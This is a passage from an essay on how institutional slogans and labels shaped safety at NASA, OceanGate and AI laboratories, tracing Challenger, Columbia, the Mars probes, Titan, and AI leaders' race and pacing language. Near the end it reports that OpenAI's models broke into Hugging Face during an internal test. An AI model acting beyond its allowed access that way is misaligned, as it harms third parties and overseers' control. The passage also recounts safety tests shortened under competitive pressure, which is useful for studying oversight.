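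The label can't explain all of this pressure. NASA had promised cheap, routine flights since the early 1970s to get the Shuttle funded at all, and by 1985 it had commitments to paying customers. But once the president announced that the test phase was over, managers would have found it harder to ask for more time to test.

### What engineers had to report and prove

Engineers in a test programme fly to learn, so they have a reason to examine each flight's results before approving the next, whereas in routine service the next flight goes ahead unless somebody finds a reason to stop it. The Rogers Commission described several changes that fit a shift from testing to routine service, but its evidence that calling the flights routine caused these changes is stronger for some than for others.

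| Change | What investigators documented | Evidence that the label was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Less reporting of safety problems | A rule change in March 1983 | The official who proposed it gave this reason in a 1986 memo |
| Fewer safety staff | Reductions at headquarters and at Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters | The Commission's inference |
| End of a panel on crew safety | A merger with another panel in 1981, before the label | NASA had planned in 1974 to keep the panel only until flight tests ended |
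| Engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Testimony about the night before Challenger's last launch | None from the two engineers who described the change |

The strongest case is the change to the reporting rule. Marshall had reported nearly all its problems to the Shuttle programme office at Johnson Space Center in Houston. After the change, it had to report only those that involved shared hardware or the connections between parts of the Shuttle. Martin Raines, Johnson's director of safety, explained in a memo that the old requirements were not productive in the operational phase. He wrote it almost four months after the accident, so he may have been looking for a respectable way to justify a change that saved effort. Still, the memo is evidence against Truly's view that the word "operational" affected only outsiders.

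Keeping the old rule might not have saved Challenger. In 1985 Marshall placed a launch constraint on the boosters, which meant it had found a problem serious enough to justify not launching. Another rule, still in force, required Marshall to tell Johnson about launch constraints, but it did not. Marshall's booster manager, Larry Mulloy, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

The problem was the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between sections of each booster. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended not launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F (−3°C). According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, one Marshall manager was "appalled" by the recommendation, and Mulloy objected that they would not be able to launch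 until April.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, testified that he and his colleagues had to prove that launching was unsafe, when engineers normally had to prove that it was safe. He couldn't put a number on the danger. A senior executive then asked Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund dropped his opposition. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

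The pump engineer could lose an argument in the same way. One leak in forty test runs proves neither that the pump will fail in a patient nor that it is safe. The result therefore depends on whether the engineer has to prove that the pump is unsafe or the other side has to prove that it is safe.

The word "operational" can't explain why this reversal happened on that particular night, because NASA had by then been calling the Shuttle operational for more than three years. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, and that he had never heard such objections from Marshall before that evening. The label may still have made a launch seem like the default. Mulloy's remark about April suggests that the schedule had something to do with the reversal, although the Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch.

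### How damaged seals became normal

NASA also began to accept damaged O-rings before the Shuttle became operational. The designers had expected that hot gas would never touch the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them to a depth of 1.3 millimetres. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody reported this at the top-level review before the third flight.

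By March 1984 Marshall had an argument for flying with damaged rings. It calculated that erosion could reach at most 2.3 millimetres, and a ring had still sealed in a laboratory test with 2.4 millimetres missing, a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in another type of joint lost 4.3 millimetres, more than twice the latest prediction for it, but flights continued.

On the night before the launch, the engineers had data that could have supported their case. All four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had suffered O-ring damage, compared with three of the twenty flights at 66°F (19°C) or warmer. But the people on the call compared only the flights with damage, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter.

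Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Each time a Shuttle returned safely with damaged O-rings, managers took it as a reason to lower their standards a little. Dillon and Tinsley later found the same habit in their experiments on near misses.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat departures from what they expected as normal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she traced a repeated sequence. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, and officially accepted the risk. The Shuttle then flew, and its safe return became evidence in the next review. Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed the rules as they understood them and didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's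 lives. On her account, urging them to be careful would have had little effect because they thought they already were.

Her account also casts doubt on the idea that NASA would have been safer if it had kept calling the Shuttle experimental. People who work on a new machine expect surprises, so a burnt O-ring may not alarm them. Calling the machine experimental makes them more cautious only if they have to explain one surprise before they risk another. By 1986 NASA was flying too often to do that. It held the main readiness review for Challenger's last flight while the previous Shuttle was still in orbit, and inspectors found new O-ring damage on that Shuttle's boosters four days after the review.

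The Rogers Commission wanted NASA to treat each flight as high-risk. It warned that the word "operational" can mislead, and said the thorough checking of the development years suited a system that was still immature. But it also criticised the "can-do" attitude that NASA had inherited from Apollo. In 1984, for example, NASA planned and flew a mission within ten months to retrieve two stray satellites. The mission succeeded, but it took people away from dull, necessary work such as planning and maintenance. Staff who think of themselves as explorers may be eager to test a new machine but neglect routine tasks such as ordering its spare parts.

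### A new description and the same planning

After the Challenger accident, NASA stopped describing the Shuttle as operational in the way an airliner is. It grounded the Shuttle for 32 months while it redesigned and tested the booster joint. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that once flights resumed, NASA continued to plan as if the Shuttle could be ready on or near any date managers set.

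The idea that the testing was over returned in 1995, when an advisory committee called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended a smaller safety organisation, "without reducing safety". Its chairman, Christopher Kraft, had argued against haste during Apollo. NASA's independent safety panel replied that the word "mature" suggested complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer at the launch site, wrote to President Clinton that NASA's plan to remove double checks was the biggest threat to crews since Challenger.

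NASA accepted Kraft's advice, and the Shuttle workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. But NASA had started cutting costs in 1991, before anyone on Kraft's committee called the Shuttle mature. The programme's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power over roughly a decade. Lack of money probably explains most of the cuts, and the word "mature" made them easier to defend.

In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had hit Shuttles before without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Engineers who wanted photographs of the wing had to show that there was a danger before they could get that evidence. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts.

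NASA was also under pressure to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by February 2004, a requirement the board called artificial. NASA headquarters had distributed a screen saver that counted down to 19 February. Unlike most metaphors, it reminded staff every day exactly what their leaders were watching. The board documented the target and the decisions about the foam, but it inferred that the target influenced those decisions.

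The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed "mischaracterizations of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental" among the organisational causes of the accident. It also listed design compromises, years of tight resources and schedule pressure, but didn't estimate how much each contributed. In *Implications for the Future of Human Space Flight* (2003), the board urged people to view all human spaceflight as developmental.

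The Rogers Commission and the Columbia board reached similar conclusions, but not independently. According to *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA history volume, Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the two accidents. Her theory guided what the board looked for, though that doesn't make the comparison wrong.

### How project teams understood "faster, better, cheaper"

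While the Shuttle programme was shrinking, NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, wanted the whole agency to work "faster, better, cheaper". For robotic missions this meant flying smaller spacecraft more often, so that NASA could accept losing one occasionally. The approach had successes. Mars Pathfinder, for example, landed in 1997, and its small rover sent back pictures of the surface.

A project manager can't use the slogan to decide which of its three goals to give up when they conflict. That problem arose with the next two Mars probes, an orbiter and a lander. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions* reports that they cost $188 million to design and build, slightly less than Pathfinder, although NASA expected three times as much science from them. Some engineers at the contractor, Lockheed Martin, worked 80 hours a week or more, and the software still got too little testing.

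A review panel found that managers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the Mars missions for NASA, believed "no cost increase was permissible". The panel concluded that pressure to meet cost and schedule goals had led people to cut too many corners. It also found that NASA headquarters thought it was setting out objectives and constraints, while JPL's managers heard demands they could not negotiate. A leader can therefore create more pressure than she intends if her staff don't think they can object.

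NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. One team had supplied thruster data in imperial units, and the navigators had treated them as metric. As the probe approached Mars, it flew too low and entered the atmosphere. A reviewer with enough time might have caught such a simple mistake.

JPL then tried to protect the lander, which was already on its way to Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Failure Board Releases Report* (1999) lists a new senior manager, revised work plans, an analysis of everything that could go wrong and daily conference calls. The lander was lost anyway in December. Investigators thought its software had probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as touchdown and shut the engines off too early. Tests before launch could have revealed this fault, but by November staff could only search for it remotely.

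### "Mission Success First"

The journalist Harwood (2000), in *Sloppy management blamed for Mars Climate Orbiter loss*, summarised the official findings as sloppy project management, lack of oversight, poor communication and shortsighted engineering. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board proposed a new slogan, "Mission Success First", in its second report, *Report on Project Management in NASA* (2000).

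The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board wanted to keep the old slogan, "faster, better, cheaper". It presented the new one as a way to improve results under the old by giving success the highest priority at every level of a project and the institution around it. The board also wanted everyone to feel accountable for the mission as well as for their own tasks. The new slogan at least ranked the goals, so an engineer who wanted another test could now argue that her managers had promised to put success before cost.

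NASA welcomed the proposal as a comprehensive strategy for all its projects, then responded to this and other reviews with a plan, *Enhancing Mission Success*. The plan is evidence that senior managers took the criticism seriously, but not that a project team behind schedule in 2001 got more time for tests. To learn that, a researcher would need to compare how often managers delayed or paid for tests before and after the change.

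Later missions don't settle whether the new slogan helped. Mars Odyssey reached its orbit in 2001 and two rovers landed safely in 2004, but NASA had also cancelled a lander planned for 2001, reorganised its Mars programme and spent far more on each rover mission than on the lost probes. Any of these changes could have helped regardless of the slogan. Outside the Mars programme, NASA still lost the comet probe CONTOUR in 2002, and the Genesis capsule crashed in 2004 when its parachutes failed to open. Genesis is a poor test of the new slogan, though, because engineers had done most of its design before 2000.

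By early 2000, NASA had decided that its staff cuts had gone too far and announced that it would hire several hundred people at its human spaceflight centres. Three years later, the board investigating the loss of the Shuttle Columbia still found schedule pressure and a weak safety organisation. A call for success may also be easier to repeat than to apply, because a manager who wants to launch on time can count an on-time launch as success.

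NASA now hands out coins for another slogan, "Yes, if", which it encourages staff to say instead of "No, because" when asked whether something is possible. The pump engineer could use this to ask for her three weeks, by agreeing to the trial if she can first find the cause of the leak. But if the leak could not be fixed, she would need to be able to say no. NASA also surveys its centres about safety culture every three years, which could be more useful than the slogan if managers act on the answers.

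### Paying passengers as "mission specialists"

The word "operational" made the Shuttle seem finished when it was still being developed. By contrast, OceanGate, an American company that took people to see the wreck of the Titanic, stressed how new its Titan submersible was and used this as a reason to avoid outside checks. Titan imploded in June 2023, killing all five people on board, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting it.

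OceanGate had not asked an independent marine organisation to certify Titan. In 2019, it argued on its website that such organisations were slow to deal with innovation and that operators' mistakes cause most accidents at sea. The first argument has some merit, since existing standards didn't cover a carbon-fibre hull like Titan's. But designers of a hull without a standard have fewer earlier results to rely on, so they need to test it more.

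The company called customers who paid for a dive "mission specialists", a title that NASA had used for some Shuttle astronauts. According to the Salina Post (2025), US Coast Guard investigators concluded that the company used the title to avoid the rules for small passenger vessels and to present its submersibles as research vessels. Former mission specialists and employees told the investigators that participants had gone purely for the ride. When someone warned Rush about the classification, he boasted that he would "buy a congressman" if anyone challenged him.

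The title probably affected customers' expectations as well as the company's legal position. Passengers expect the crew to have dealt with the danger, while members of an expedition expect to share it. OceanGate's customers signed a waiver that called Titan experimental and mentioned possible death. But 6abc's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* describes the finding that Rush falsely claimed large safety margins and misled these customers about testing. They therefore accepted the risks of exploration without information that explorers would want.

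The investigators found that OceanGate threatened to sue or dismiss many people who spoke up. In 2018 it dismissed David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, after he wrote an inspection report that questioned the hull, and it later sued him. The Independent's *Titan sub disaster report latest* (2025) adds that the company used firings to discourage others from raising concerns, and that its practices differed glaringly from its written safety rules.

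The purpose of the firings is partly inferred, and Rush was no longer alive to dispute it. Some witnesses had also quarrelled with the company. But whatever Rush intended, the dismissals and threats would have discouraged other employees from raising concerns, much as the surgeon's silence over a dropped vein taught hospital staff what to expect.

The clearest test of whether OceanGate was exploring came in 2022, when Titan made a loud bang as it returned from the Titanic and sensors on its hull recorded a change. Scientists on a real research expedition would have wanted to know what the sensors had detected. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) reports that OceanGate should have analysed these data and acted on them, but did not. The company took Titan back to the Titanic the next year.

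Weak regulation and lack of money also mattered. In a statement carried by PBS's *Titan submersible disaster that killed 5 on way to Titanic ruins*, Jason Neubauer, who led the investigation, called for stronger oversight of operators who are "exploring new concepts" outside existing rules. OceanGate depended on selling dives and was short of money by 2023, so Rush would have had reasons to keep diving even if he had never used the language of innovation.

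### When exploration leads to more testing

People can call their work exploration whether they add safety checks or skip them. NASA's engineers and Rush were both working on something new, but the engineers treated that as a reason to check everything twice during the Shuttle's development, while Rush treated it as a reason to do without a certificate at OceanGate.

Safety seems to have depended on whether an unexplained result could stop the next trip. Before the Challenger accident, managers could waive the constraint on the boosters, and at OceanGate Rush could ignore the bang. After Challenger, nobody could fly a Shuttle until engineers had redesigned and tested the joint. A rule that requires an explanation before the next flight works whether people call the flight a test or a routine trip, provided managers can't easily waive the rule.

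It also mattered who could enforce such a rule. Marshall's safety office reported to the director responsible for developing the hardware it checked, and OceanGate's employees depended on Rush for their jobs. People in both organisations understood the danger well enough to object but could not stop the next launch or dive themselves. Someone with less to gain might have been readier to stop it, although an independent inspector can also be wrong or give in to pressure.

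A required test can do harm if nobody studies its results. Technicians checked the booster joints for leaks by forcing air into them, and in time they raised the pressure to make the check more reliable. The higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the putty that protected the O-rings, and the Rogers Commission thought this was a likely cause of the growing O-ring damage. Managers didn't notice that the damage had become more common after the pressure went up.

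## The language AI laboratories use with their own staff

Investigators of the Shuttle and Titan losses could collect memos and question witnesses under oath. Outsiders know less about how AI companies talk to their staff, and most of what they know comes from leaks, lawsuits, company websites and former employees.

### Races and emergencies

In February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sent a memo to the team that builds Gemini, the company's main AI model. He wrote that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and that Google could win it but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts, according to 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*. The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*, which published the memo in full, reports that he called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity" and recommended coming to the office at least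 every weekday. By "nanny products" he presumably meant products that restrict their users too much.

According to Fortune, Brin also complained that people who did the bare minimum demoralised everyone else. The New York Times said that the memo did not change Google's official policy of at least three days a week in the office. The founder's wish therefore differed from the written rule, and staff probably learned from their own managers which one counted. The memo called the work a race, but it also asked for longer hours and fewer restrictions. If people worked less carefully afterwards, those requests, rather than the metaphor, could be the cause.

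The race metaphor also appears in private messages. In October 2023 Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, told a researcher that their goal had to be GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and that they needed to "win this race". The message became public in a copyright lawsuit, and Slashdot's *'Mistral is Peanuts For Us'* reprints it.

Arbel and Tokson mention that Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, where engineers tried to work out how DeepSeek had built it. But people often call any room for urgent work a war room, and the phrase may no longer make them think of war. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, he ran his campaign to return from a "war room" at home and stopped at six each evening for Negronis, according to a New Yorker article that the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI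 #16*.

A leader can also describe a race without using the words "race" or "win", so a search for those words would miss it. In an October 2022 email, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. The email became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and the programmer Willison (2026) reprints the passage.

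"Code red" is the best-known emergency phrase. Google declared one in 2022 over OpenAI's ChatGPT. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten the future of the company's search engine (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared one in December 2025, two weeks after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's best on several measures. He told staff it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" (Fortune, 2025). A person familiar with his memo said it called for a "surge" to improve the chatbot, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) lists advertising and autonomous agents among the projects it delayed.

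In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, says leaders declare a code red to focus everyone on one goal and explicitly tell employees to drop lower-priority tasks. The phrase therefore comes with clearer instructions than NASA's "faster, better, cheaper", which left managers to guess which part to give up. The effect on safety depends on whether testing counts as a lower-priority task. Google and OpenAI both declared these emergencies over a rival's product, but a company could also declare one over a fault in its own model.

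Altman had sounded calmer only weeks earlier. In a November 2025 memo, he asked staff to stay focused on "very ambitious bets", even if that left OpenAI "temporarily behind", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Braces for Turbulence as Google Surges*. Anyone who classified the company's language by the December memo alone would miss this earlier willingness to fall behind for a while.

### Different uses of the bomb project

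In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In the email, reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin "a Manhattan Project for AI". He suggested recruiting many of the top 50 or so researchers, paying them like start-up employees and letting the technology belong to the world through a nonprofit. His plan shared the Manhattan Project's gathering of talent and its aim of being first, but not its military ownership.

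In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman applied the comparison to a rival, warning American intelligence officials of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project". He said that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. When the officials asked for evidence, he said he had "heard things". Altman does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that the company "started like Los Alamos", as a group of scientists and tinkerers at the cutting edge (quoted in Willison, 2025). He used the comparison to describe exploration and mentioned no enemy. He had not seen that early period himself, since he spent just over a year at OpenAI, while it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people. He may have picked up the comparison from colleagues, which would make it part of how staff talk to each other, or it may be his own.

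Press reports describe staff at Anthropic reading histories of the atomic bomb. Someone could read such a book as a guide to doing difficult science quickly, or as a warning about scientists who finish a weapon and then have little say in its use. The books' popularity doesn't show which lesson the staff took from them.

### Missions that include a rival

OpenAI's mission was also a race from the beginning. In an early email to Musk, listed in The Tech Emails Files, Altman proposed "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". Another email in the collection includes the sentence "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship", referring to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The email's writer shares the concern. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, people with this fear have very high enmity, meaning they think a rival's success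 would be about as bad as a disaster.

The mission also helped OpenAI hire. Programmers took significant pay cuts to work there, and Zvi thinks the belief that they were the good guys was a key selling point, perhaps the main one.

OpenAI's official mission statement has since become shorter. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company eventually dropped the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions year by year and finds that the 2024 revision left a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The revision is weaker evidence of a change in priorities than Gioino's headline suggests, because OpenAI's 2018 Charter already defined the mission in nearly the same words and dealt with safety separately.

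### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI says it is concerned about AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

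In the race model's terms, the clause is an attempt to lower enmity. Employees who believe it can count some rivals' success as their own, and OpenAI adds that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* similarly interprets the Charter as ranking competitive and financial goals below the organisation's charitable purpose. But the promise covers only rivals that share OpenAI's values and take safety seriously, so staff who think no rival qualifies can keep racing without feeling that they are breaking it.

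According to the New Yorker, Dario Amodei put preserving the Charter's assistance clause at the top of a list of safety demands while OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft in 2019. Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was then a senior researcher at OpenAI. He then discovered that the contract let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, and he recalled thinking that 80% of the Charter "was just betrayed". He says Altman denied that the provision existed, so he read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman, who doesn't remember this. The Charter promises assistance and does not mention a merger, so OpenAI could still have kept its word in other ways, such as by lending researchers. But a merger would have been the most complete way to assist, and it would have needed Microsoft's agreement.

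OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause in 2023, describing it as a commitment to help other organisations with safety "instead of racing with them".

It is unclear whether the clause in OpenAI's Charter about stepping aside still applies. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, listed five principles that guide OpenAI's work, and the clause was not among them. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside. But Altman did not write that his principles replaced the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website, with the clause, in late June 2026.

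Altman wrote that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the Charter's old promise because it doesn't depend on a rival being ahead, but weaker because it sets no trigger and doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing. If an employee cited the Charter to argue for helping a competitor, a manager who disagreed could cite the principles in response.

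### "Race to the top" and "pacing"

Anthropic's leaders publicly call their strategy a "race to the top", and the phrase appears in the company's published values. The idea is that when one company adopts a good safety practice, its rivals come under pressure to copy it. The phrase still presents the work as a race, but one in which companies compete on safety.

The phrase might encourage caution by leading people to expect others to behave well, as the Community label did in the game experiments. But staff can also use it to justify speed, because Anthropic has most influence over its rivals while its models are among the best. Companies can copy each other's safety practices and still push each other to work faster. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the two companies' rivalry.

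"Pacing" became popular in 2026 and seems to have spread from staff to executives. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who all worked on safety at OpenAI until it dismissed them, credit Jasmine Wang, one of the three, with coining the term. They write that it became popular through the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which 394 OpenAI employees signed. In September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman promptly supported it, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

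"Pacing" is also a running term. Runners pace themselves to finish well, and a pacesetter may be the fastest person on the track, so people who disagree about how fast to go can all use the word. Unlike "race", it implies that speed is a choice.

Later that September, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). In October he spoke to employees about how the industry could safely develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the talk. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese retelling, lists the options as international inspections like those for nuclear technology, a merger of the main laboratories, and one company so far ahead that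 it can stop the rest. Altman preferred inspections and opposed letting one company dominate. He also said OpenAI could not let itself fall behind.

The two speeches are compatible if every company slows down together. Until that happens, an employee who wants to delay a launch for more tests could cite the first speech, and her manager could answer with the second. According to Huxiu, Anthropic plans to be more specific in a policy on the pace of AI research, due by 15 January 2027.

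### The case against race talk

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that both an actual AI race and talk of one could lead people to cut corners on safety and governance and increase the risk of conflict. They thought the research community had a role in responding, and looked for ways to describe the rush to build AI that would encourage collaboration.

Later critics have also questioned whether the metaphor is accurate. *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay in Time, points out that somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but the AI itself may win this one. The essay compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because Bob might, and he expects to be more careful than Bob. His reasoning resembles that of a laboratory that considers itself the responsible one. The essay adds that most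 people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but race talk helps researchers and investors who want fame or money to present their interests as necessities.

Arbel and Tokson argue that race talk can create a race. They also expect people under race pressure to hand too many decisions to AI systems, which act faster than humans. They quote the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who went beyond metaphor by telling his department which risk to accept in military AI. He said that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment between humans and AI.

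One argument for describing AI research to staff as a race is that the competition is real and they deserve to hear about it. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like push towards ever more powerful models. Employees read about their rivals' new models, and a leader who never mentioned them would seem evasive.

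This is a good argument for telling staff the facts about competitors, but a weaker one for using the phrase "the final race", which implies that the race will soon end and that the result will last. A candid speech would also include the points Arbel and Tokson made in May 2026, that laboratories were changing places on performance rankings every month and that rivals quickly copy whatever the leader discovers.

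The main disagreement is about whether one company could gain a permanent lead. If AI systems become able to improve themselves, a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up, and "the final race" would be accurate. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity. The third option in Altman's talk assumes that a permanent lead is possible. People who agree with him have a reason to talk of a race that the scientists in Hill and Stein's research did not have, because those scientists kept most of their citations after losing.

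### What leaks and court exhibits leave out

The table classifies the main examples by how outsiders learned of them. "Internal" means the original words are available, and "second-hand" means somebody else reported or excerpted them.

| Wording | Speaker and audience | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Manhattan Project for AI", 2015 | Altman to Musk | Internal, court record |
| Stop competing and assist, 2018 | OpenAI to everyone | Public |
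| "Before Stability or someone else does", 2022 | Altman to OpenAI's board | Internal, court record |
| "Code red", 2022 | Google to its staff | Second-hand |
| "Win this race", 2023 | Al-Dahle to a Meta researcher | Internal, court record |
| "War rooms", 2025 | Meta to its engineers | Second-hand |
| "The final race to A.G.I.", 2025 | Brin to the Gemini team | Internal, leaked in full |
| "Started like Los Alamos", 2025 | French-Owen to his readers | Public |
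| Histories of the bomb | Anthropic staff among themselves | Second-hand |
| "Temporarily behind", 2025 | Altman to OpenAI staff | Second-hand |
| "Code red", 2025 | Altman to OpenAI staff | Second-hand, though Chen discussed it publicly |
| "Race to the top" | Anthropic to everyone | Public |
| "Pacing", 2026 | OpenAI staff, then executives | Public |
| Cannot afford to fall behind, 2026 | Altman to OpenAI staff | Second-hand, in translation |

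Brin's memo is the only internal message in the table that went to a large group of staff and that outsiders can read in full. Outsiders have at most fragments of the others addressed to staff. Two people who knew about the meeting relayed Altman's remark about falling behind to two reporters at The Information, and it was then translated into Chinese. It is therefore good evidence of his position but unreliable as a record of his exact words.

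Dramatic messages are also more likely to leak. The code red of December 2025 made headlines, but Chen said that OpenAI had declared others before. If those drew little notice outside the company, a routine reminder to finish a test will hardly ever reach a journalist. Lawyers choose exhibits that help their side, and the emails in these cases mostly show executives writing to each other. Eight of the fourteen entries concern OpenAI, partly because Musk sued its chief executive, and none comes from a Chinese laboratory.

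The biggest gap in the evidence concerns what team leaders say every day, which mattered so much in the factory Zohar and Polachek studied. The critiques of race rhetoric rely on argument and public examples, not on a systematic sample of internal messages. Willison's comparison of OpenAI's mission statements is systematic, but it covers one short public text.

A study of laboratories' internal language could draw a random sample of staff meetings and team messages from several companies. Readers who did not know which company a message came from would record its frame and target. A cheaper method, which would not require access to confidential memos, would be to copy the factory trial and phone employees at random times to ask what their manager last said about speed and safety.

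## Risk taking, secrecy and dissent at AI laboratories since 2024

Outsiders can't read most of what AI companies tell their staff, but they can see some of what the companies do. Since 2024 OpenAI has shortened its safety tests and later paused training. It has also tried to stop former employees from criticising it, and later let outside investigators in. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have protested more openly. Leaders' wording may explain some of this, but so may competition, money and the dangers researchers found in new models.

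### Less time for tests

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to keep to the launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

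The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some people testing OpenAI's next model, o3, had less than a week for their safety checks, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. Its sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months, though faster tests aren't necessarily worse.

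That same month OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it tests for severe risks. The new version lets the company adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, such as announcing the change and first judging that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, the written policy is stronger evidence that competition can affect safeguards than complaints from unnamed testers are.

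Competition is therefore the best explanation for the shorter tests, though it is hard to separate from financial motives, because an early release also attracts customers and investors. No published record shows whether leaders described the work to testers as a race. Even if they did, the launch date would have limited the tests more directly, as Kennedy's deadline did when NASA cut its uncrewed test flights.

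### Two pauses while rivals kept going

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error using rewards. The pause covered the newest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The company gave two reasons. In July its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was meant to be an internal test. Other tests suggested that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have hacking abilities rated "critical" under OpenAI's own framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources to safety.

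OpenAI was under financial and competitive pressure not to slow down. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes investors who were disappointed that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic. OpenAI's quarterly revenue had risen by 18% to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring, one of its new safeguards, used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

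New technical danger therefore explains the August pause best. Liu also mentions sceptics who thought the pause might be marketing, or a respectable excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily rule out either, but the break-in was real and only weeks old. Embarrassment over it may have added to the company's concern about the models.

The pause was also only partial. Altman said he still expected to release a new model soon. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August.

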